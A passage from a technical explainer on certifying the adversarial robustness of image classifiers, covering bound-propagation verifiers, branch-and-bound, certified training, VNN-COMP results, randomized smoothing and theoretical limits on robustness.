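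If the ranges entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b, the ranges leaving its linear part have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing the ranges for every layer takes about as long as running the network twice.

### Straight lines in place of each ReLU

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Suppose that a neuron receives a value z between l and u before its ReLU. The verifier needs an approximation only for uncertain neurons, where l is negative and u is positive. Fast-Lin, a method that Weng and colleagues published together with Fast-Lip, encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

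u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line runs through the origin with the same slope.

In the example, with ε below 1, the first neuron is always on and outputs exactly x + 1. The second has l = −ε and u = ε, so its output is at most (x + ε)/2. Therefore

g(x) ≥ x + 1 − (x + ε)/2 = 1 + x/2 − ε/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −ε, where it equals 1 − ε. Linear relaxation therefore certifies every radius below 1, so its lower bound equals the true distance. Linear relaxation does better than intervals because x appears in both terms and partly cancels.

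For a deeper network the verifier works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line, since both replacements can only reduce the sum. This leaves a linear function of the layer before, and the verifier repeats the step until it reaches the input. The result is a bound of the form a·x + b, whose minimum over the ball is

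a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q,

where x₀ is the original input and the q-norm is the dual of the norm that measures the change.

Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges. The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so the verifier must run the same backward calculation for the neurons of every hidden layer before running it for the margin. Even so, Weng and colleagues bounded networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on a single processor core. On networks small enough for the exact verifier Reluplex, their methods were over 10,000 times faster, and their bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact distances.

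CROWN, another method from 2018, improves on the lower line. A line through the origin with any slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, so any slope in this range gives a valid bound. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller gap, and it also handles activation functions other than ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes within this range by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. If this search ends in a poor local optimum, the bound is looser but still valid.

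### The limit on treating neurons separately

No choice of lines can remove all the looseness. The smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u is a triangle formed by the upper line and the ReLU's own two pieces. A linear program can use all three sides for every neuron at once, which gives the tightest bounds possible when each neuron is relaxed separately. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such programs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that the gap between the certified bounds and PGD attacks hardly narrowed.

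The loss appears as soon as two neurons share two inputs. Consider the margin

h(x₁, x₂) = 3 − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

at the point (0, 0), with an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The two neurons can never add up to more than 2ε, so the true distance is 1.5. At the point (ε, 0), each neuron receives ε and outputs ε. But each neuron's range is −2ε to 2ε, and the triangle for that range allows an output of up to 1.5ε. The relaxed sum can therefore reach 3ε, and the best single-neuron relaxation certifies a radius of only 1. A tighter bound needs a constraint that covers both neurons together, or a way to avoid the approximation.

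### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound avoids the approximation by handling a neuron's two states separately. In the first example with ε = 0.75, intervals give a lower limit of −0.5 on the margin, so they prove nothing. Branch-and-bound divides the inputs according to whether the second neuron is on.

- If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.25.
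- If x is at most 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at least 0.25, so the margin is again at least 0.25.

Both cases are safe, so the radius is certified. The same split works for every ε below 1, so even intervals give the true distance after one split. In the two-input example, fixing the states of both neurons gives four cases with a linear margin in each, and recovers the distance of 1.5.

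The number of cases can double with every split, and 30 uncertain neurons have more than a billion combinations of states. A practical verifier therefore computes a quick bound for each case, drops the cases that the bound proves safe, and splits only the rest. Whether it finishes in time depends on how soon it can prove most cases safe.

β-CROWN made the quick bounds aware of the splits. Suppose that a case contains only inputs for which z ≤ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, the term βz is never positive there, so the minimum of g + βz over the whole ball can't exceed the minimum of g within the case. The verifier can therefore add the term, keep its fast backward calculation, and adjust β by gradient ascent along with the slopes. It processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

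*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the successor methods that the verifier α,β-CROWN now combines. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some impossible behaviour that the relaxation allows. A cutting plane can involve several neurons, so the single-neuron limit no longer applies. BICCOS derives more cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search, and GenBaB extends splitting to nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

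### Exact computation and its difficulty

An exact method can hand the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. For an uncertain neuron with input z and output a, mixed-integer programming introduces a variable s that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

These constraints force a to be 0 when s is 0 and to equal z when s is 1. The solver then finds the smallest change that brings the margin to zero, which is 1 in the example. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle from the linear program, so the solver's search is in effect branch-and-bound on the values of s.

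Tjeng and colleagues used this formulation for their exact MNIST results. Its speed depends on tight ranges, because a neuron whose range shows that it is always on or always off needs no s. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the ranges. Reluplex instead splits a neuron only when the search requires it. According to Weng and colleagues, it could still take a few hours to answer a single query on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

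Katz and co-authors, who developed Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof uses a small network to represent 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must assign true or false to variables so that every clause, such as "A or B or C", is true. If the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Fractional inputs such as one half can be ruled out with a second output for each variable, a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all these outputs zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

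Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

Both results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

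### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The margin in the running example can also be written as

g(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)).

This network gives the same output as the original for every input. Its inner neuron lies between 0 and ε, so the interval lower bound on the margin is 1 − ε and the certified radius is 1, compared with only 0.5 for the original. The certified radius can therefore change with the weights even when the function, and so the minimal distortion, stays the same.

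Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, instead rewrites a network so that it has more uncertain neurons but computes the same function. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the Relusplitter set, which also includes the original networks. A simple tool that attacks with PGD and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting solved 43% of them.

Neither ordinary nor adversarial training optimizes the weights to be easy to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 73.26% of the test images correctly after AutoAttack with ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, but branch-and-bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At 8/255, another adversarially trained network classified 41.62% correctly after AutoAttack, and branch-and-bound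 certified none of the first 500.

Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. For each training image, it computes the worst margins that the intervals allow and uses them in the usual loss. The result is an upper bound on the worst loss that any permitted change can cause, so lowering it makes the network provably more robust. Adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on that worst loss.

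Loose intervals have usually worked better in training than tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. However, training on intervals alone substantially reduces ordinary accuracy, because the network has to guard against combinations of neuron values that never occur.

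Current methods therefore mix the two objectives. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss at an adversarial example) + α · (interval loss),

with α between 0 and 1. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training itself proves nothing. The proof comes afterwards, from a branch-and-bound verifier that is much tighter than the intervals.

The newest variants also learn from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, only the gain in ordinary accuracy was larger than the variation between runs. Melis and colleagues instead train the network to match the teacher's class probabilities, and report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified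 accuracy than with feature matching in the same set-up.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, runs every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

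α,β-CROWN won in 2026 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
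|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts aren't success rates on typical images. For the transformers and the residual networks, each benchmark's organisers removed images that a CROWN-style bound could already certify. For the transformers, they also removed images that PGD could attack.

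The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has well over a thousand times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which probably leaves few neurons uncertain. The transformer problems allow changes of 1/255 to all 3,072 input values, and the attention mechanism adds nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

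The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because it contains almost no images with known adversarial examples. On other benchmarks, the judges penalised ten of ACT's answers. They also penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A method can be sound in theory while its implementation contains errors, apart from the rounding errors of computer arithmetic.

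Even the best verifiers still run out of time on some images when checking networks with certified training. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

### Certified and empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kaulen describes these networks as state of the art. The table below shows the two strongest on CIFAR-10 next to De Palma's. All figures are percentages of test images, for ℓ∞ changes of the stated size.

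| Network | Distortion | No attack | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen) | 2/255 | 83.54 | not reported | 66.04 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 2/255 | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 (500 images) |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen) | 8/255 | 57.19 | not reported | 35.49 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 8/255 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| Adversarial training (De Palma) | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 (500 images) |

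De Palma notes that at a distance of 8/255, networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 do better than ReLU networks, and the best of them certify about 40% of the images.

Empirical accuracy is far higher. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network from 2023 classifies 93.27% of unchanged images correctly and 71.07% under attack, and newer entries reach about 74% under attack. RobustBench has no ranking at 2/255, but a model that withstands changes of up to 8/255 also withstands smaller ones, so the best empirical accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high.

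Loose proofs explain little of this gap. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify. For CC-Dist at 8/255, certified accuracy is 1.35 points below this bound. At 2/255 the difference is about 6 points. It consists of images that the verifier couldn't settle in time and images with adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

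The rest of the gap comes from the networks themselves. At 8/255, the 2023 network on RobustBench scores about 36 points above CC-Dist's certified accuracy. Around 5 of those points separate CC-Dist from De Palma's adversarially trained network of the same design when both face AutoAttack, and this is roughly the accuracy lost by making the network verifiable. Almost 30 points separate De Palma's small network from the one on RobustBench, which is much larger and was trained on 50 million synthetic images. The split is approximate because the training methods also differ.

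Certified accuracy has not benefited from larger networks in the same way. When Kaulen widened his network, certified accuracy fell from 35.49% to 34.60% at 8/255 and from 66.04% to 60.28% at 2/255, although ordinary accuracy rose at 2/255. The verifier ran out of time at 2/255 on 14.33% of the images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one, so the wider network may be more robust.

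## Lower bounds for classifiers that average over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound without any analysis of the network's weights or layers. It turns the network into a new classifier, which labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The bound depends on how large the majority is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the formula that most later work uses and applied it to full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence could handle at the time.

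### A certificate for a different classifier

Call the original network f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds a random vector η to the input, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c.

The certificate applies to g, not to f. Suppose f outputs B in a thin slab, where a particular pixel is between 0.01 and 0.02 brighter than in x, and A everywhere else. The minimal distortion of f at x is then 0.01. With σ = 0.5, only about 0.8% of the noisy copies of x fall in the slab, so the formula below certifies g up to a distance of 1.20. Anyone who evaluates the smoothed network but deploys the original has no such guarantee.

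### Deriving the radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

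The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with these two probabilities. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ, so some of the noisy copies that used to land in the region where f outputs A now land outside it. A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ loses the most probability of all regions that start with probability p_A. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

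The boundary of that half-space lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After a move of length r, the probability of A is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of the runner-up is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal when r = R, so A remains more probable than the runner-up at every shorter distance.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.163. An attacker who moves the image by 1.0 can reduce the probability of A from 99% to about 63% at worst, so A is still the majority class.

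The formula also divides a margin by a slope. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that, for any f, the function Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for each class c. The difference between two such functions can therefore fall by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the difference by that rate gives R. Hein and Andriushchenko had to derive a limit on the slope from the network's weights, but here the noise sets the limit, so the base classifier can be of any size and design.

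If f is a linear two-class model, g gives the same answers as f and R is the exact distance to the boundary. The single-input classifier from the section on slopes also has a single boundary point, at 0.198, although it isn't linear. Smoothing certifies exactly 0.198 for this classifier, while the slope formula could certify at most 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would make g fail. A particular g may still be far more robust than R indicates. In the slab example, at most 0.8% of the noise lands in the slab wherever the input moves, so g outputs A everywhere and no attack exists at any distance, even though R is 1.20.

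Dividing R by the square root of the number of values in the image converts it to the ℓ∞ norm, because changing each of d values by ε gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, the square root of which is about 388. The radius of 1.163 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.0030, or about 0.76/255.

### The sampling behind each certificate

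Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class appears. The first 100 can't be reused because picking the class with the highest count tends to bias that count upward. From the second count, the procedure computes a lower confidence limit on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.001. It takes one minus this limit as the upper limit on p_B, so the radius becomes σ times Φ⁻¹ of the lower limit. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

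Small samples make the certified radius much smaller. If 99% of the noisy copies agree and σ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.99 with 1,000 and 1.145 with 100,000. It would be 1.163 if p_A were known exactly.

The sample size also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all n copies agree, the confidence limit is α^(1/n), so no certified radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, that is 3.20σ for 10,000 copies and 3.81σ for 100,000. The maximum applies even to a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has no adversarial examples. This maximum is why graphs of certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers fall suddenly to zero at some distance.

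Each certificate has a probability of up to α of being false, so if someone certifies 10,000 images with α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as ten. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower error rate would require many more noisy copies. But the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so doubling it is enough to lower α from one in a thousand to one in a million without reducing the largest radius that can be certified.

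The computing time is a more serious problem. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate is faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions. A change just inside the certified radius may leave A with barely more than half the probability. The ideal classifier g still returns A, but a program that uses a limited sample can't determine which class is more likely, so it abstains.

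Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reduces the number of copies needed when the only question is whether an image is safe at a given distance. Ten copies may be enough to show that an image can't be certified, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. But one can't check an ordinary confidence interval after every copy and stop when it looks good, because each check adds another chance of error. One of Voráček's methods checks only when the number of copies reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check. These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues.

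### A faster method that does not give a certificate

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) certifies an image without any noisy runs. The method replaces most of the network with its linear approximation at x, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread the logits of that approximation, and fits a simple probability distribution to the result. It then samples from this distribution to get the usual confidence limit on p_A, which goes into Cohen's formula. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

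The confidence limit covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real network. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the fitting step, assuming that the logits vary little. They justify the linear approximation for small noise but don't bound its error. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise vector is typically about 28 long.

Their own results suggest that the error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report correctly classifying and certifying 85.4% of images at radius zero or more. Ordinary smoothing, which uses real noisy copies, reaches 8.4% with the same kind of training. For a linear model, the smoothed radius equals the input's distance from the boundary, so the method probably returns something close to the linearised distance rather than a lower bound.

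### Making the network accurate under noise

The formula holds for any f, but R is large only if f recognises noisy images, which is the main condition in practice. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, training on noisy images raised the figure for ordinary smoothing from 8.4% to 63.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 0.4% to 56.5% on ImageNet.

Another option is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the proof needs no change. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and so have already learned to denoise. They picked the step whose noise level matches σ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass. Running all the remaining steps took far longer and made the classifier less accurate. They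 suggest that each extra step adds new noise and can only destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also attributes higher variance to extra denoising steps.

A denoised image still differs from the original, and the difference grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore train the classifier on denoised images, adjusting the noise to increase the classifier's loss.

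The choice of σ remains a compromise between certifying more images at small radii and certifying any at large ones. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 86.6% of the images at radius zero but none at radius 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 noisy copies is 0.80. With σ = 1.0, the same classifier certified 19.3% at radius 1.0 but only 48.0% at radius zero.

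Sun and colleagues let a second network choose σ for each image. The proof then requires σ to stay constant around the image, since otherwise an attacker could change the noise level along with the image. So they smooth the second network too, certify its choice, and use the smaller of the two radii. They split the error probability equally between the two certificates. On one graphics card, this takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

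The tables give certified accuracy in per cent for ℓ2 changes up to the stated size. α is 0.001 in the three results where it is reported. The first table is for ImageNet.

| Method | Noisy copies | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 100,000 | 57–67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 10,000 | 60.0–82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
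| Denoiser and adversarial noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 10,000 | 68–79 | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| σ chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

The second is for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Noisy copies | No attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 100,000 | 65–75 | 61 | 43 | 32 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned (Carlini and colleagues) | 100,000 | 87.3–91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 |
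| Denoiser and adversarial noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 10,000 | 75.2 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| σ chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 |

The first three rows of each table give results for the best noise level (σ) at each distance, so one row can combine several classifiers. The last row is a single classifier, and its "no attack" figure is certified accuracy at distance zero. Choosing σ per image doesn't always beat the best fixed σ. In the ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 and no fine-tuning had certified accuracy of 64.4% at distance 0.5 and 52.4% at distance 1.0. Both figures are higher than those for their per-image method, but the fixed-σ classifier certified nothing at distance 2.0.

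Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. On CIFAR-10 they used 500 images and a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues, whose model was also trained on a much larger set of photographs.

Smoothing certifies much larger ℓ2 distances than networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a distance of 1.0 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of the images with smoothing, while LipNeXt, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, certified 22.4%. However, LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per certificate, and its guarantee is deterministic.

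*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) adds more noise to some pixels than to others. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, and its ℓ2 radius depends on the pixel with the least noise. The paper also reports accuracy by a volume-based measure, which uses the geometric mean of the noise levels. The volume-based figure isn't a lower bound on ℓ2 distortion, because an attacker can change the pixel with the least noise. For two pixels with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.3, three times the level that limits the radius.

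### Limits for ℓ∞ changes in high dimension

To certify the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on ImageNet through the ℓ2 radius, R must be at least 12.2. With σ = 1, the ceiling on R reaches 12.2 only with more than 10³⁴ noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Researchers have found suitable noise for ℓ1 changes, but several results from 2020 make it unlikely that any exists for ℓ∞.

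Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every possible noise distribution. They assumed that the guarantee must hold for all base classifiers, whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than s in probability. Such a guarantee is possible only if the noise around x and the noise around any permitted x + δ are hard to tell apart, because otherwise some base classifier could separate them and make g change its answer. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so the noise must be large enough to hide a move of that length. For ℓp changes with p above 2, they proved that the variance in 99% of the pixels must be at least of the order of

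ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − s)/s².

For ℓ∞, this grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. They conclude that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √d, is already almost optimal.

Two other papers reached similar limits under different assumptions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) assumes independent, identically distributed noise in each pixel and finds that no such noise scales essentially better with dimension than Gaussian noise. According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), the largest certifiable ℓp radius in this setting shrinks like 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) assumes two classes and a certificate based only on the probability of a correct answer under noise. It finds that no smoothing method can certify more than trivial accuracy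 under these assumptions once the ℓ∞ radius exceeds order 1/√d.

These theorems describe how the limits grow with dimension, but the constants still allow some robustness at present image sizes. For 8/255 on ImageNet with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the explicit bound of Blum and colleagues requires an average noise level of only about 0.06 per pixel, while the Gaussian certificate requires 5.2. Large noise doesn't always make an image unrecognisable, and Cohen and colleagues point out that images with higher resolution tolerate more of it. If a picture is enlarged from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels by repeating each pixel, a classifier can average every block of 16 copies and withstand four times the noise. The ℓ2 radius and √d both quadruple, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Real photographs contain new detail at higher resolution, so they gain less from averaging.

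On small images, converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ can still compete with deterministic verification. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255, so the 65.5% that Carlini and colleagues certify at that radius also holds for 2/255. The best network that Kaulen verified layer by layer reaches 66.04% at 2/255. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and smoothing falls far behind. The classifier of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% at a radius of 1.75, compared with 35.49% for Kaulen's at 8/255.

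A method can get around the limits by dropping one of their assumptions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* suggests collecting more information about the base classifier than its class probabilities, or using the fact that there are more than two classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius from local Lipschitz continuity to narrow the gap between the certified and empirical robustness of smoothed classifiers. If the extra information is a bound on how fast the network's output can change, someone has to prove that bound first, and the certificate no longer holds for every network.

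## Limits on the distortion that any classifier can withstand

The certificates described above each apply to one classifier. If most images have no certificate at some distortion, a better network or a tighter proof might supply one, unless the data distribution makes that impossible. Several proven limits hold for every possible classifier on a given data distribution, usually stated as lower bounds on adversarial error. If every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 16% at some distortion, no method can certify more than 84% of inputs from that data distribution at that distortion.

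### Why errors lie close to most points in high dimension

The squared coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. A classifier might make errors only on a cap at one end of the sphere, where the first coordinate exceeds some value b. If the cap covers 1% of the surface, b ≈ 0.104 in 500 dimensions. Most other points have a first coordinate near zero, so they lie only about 0.1 from the cap. Any other error region of the same area would be even closer to a random point on average, by an isoperimetric inequality.

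Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this argument to artificial data. Their two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, with points spread evenly over each. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

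Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.104. Doubling the distance requires an error rate below two in a million.

The trained networks came close to this limit. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that moved along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

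The limit disappears if the model makes no errors, and a perfect classifier for this data is easy to write down. It checks whether the length of the input exceeds 1.15. An attacker has to change the length by 0.15 to fool it, and moving along the sphere has no effect. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) raises this objection and concludes that the task is hard only for particular network designs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

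Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) also start from a classifier that makes some ordinary errors. They assume a data distribution in which most points lie near any region of non-negligible probability. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, point out that such results are uninformative until the attacker's budget passes a threshold that depends on the space. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes limits that depend on ordinary errors from limits that hold even for a classifier that makes none.

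### Limits from how spread out the data are

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the assumption about errors with one about the data. Their images fill part of a cube in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where evenly spread images would have density 1. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

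1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the probability is above 99.9%. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions. In a cube with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are typically about 22.6 apart, so a change of length 1 is small.

But real classes are far more concentrated. If the images of a class used only half the range of each pixel value, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18.4, more than ten times the ℓ2 size of a change of 8/255 to every value. If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to give such a class a finite density, but U may still be enormous.

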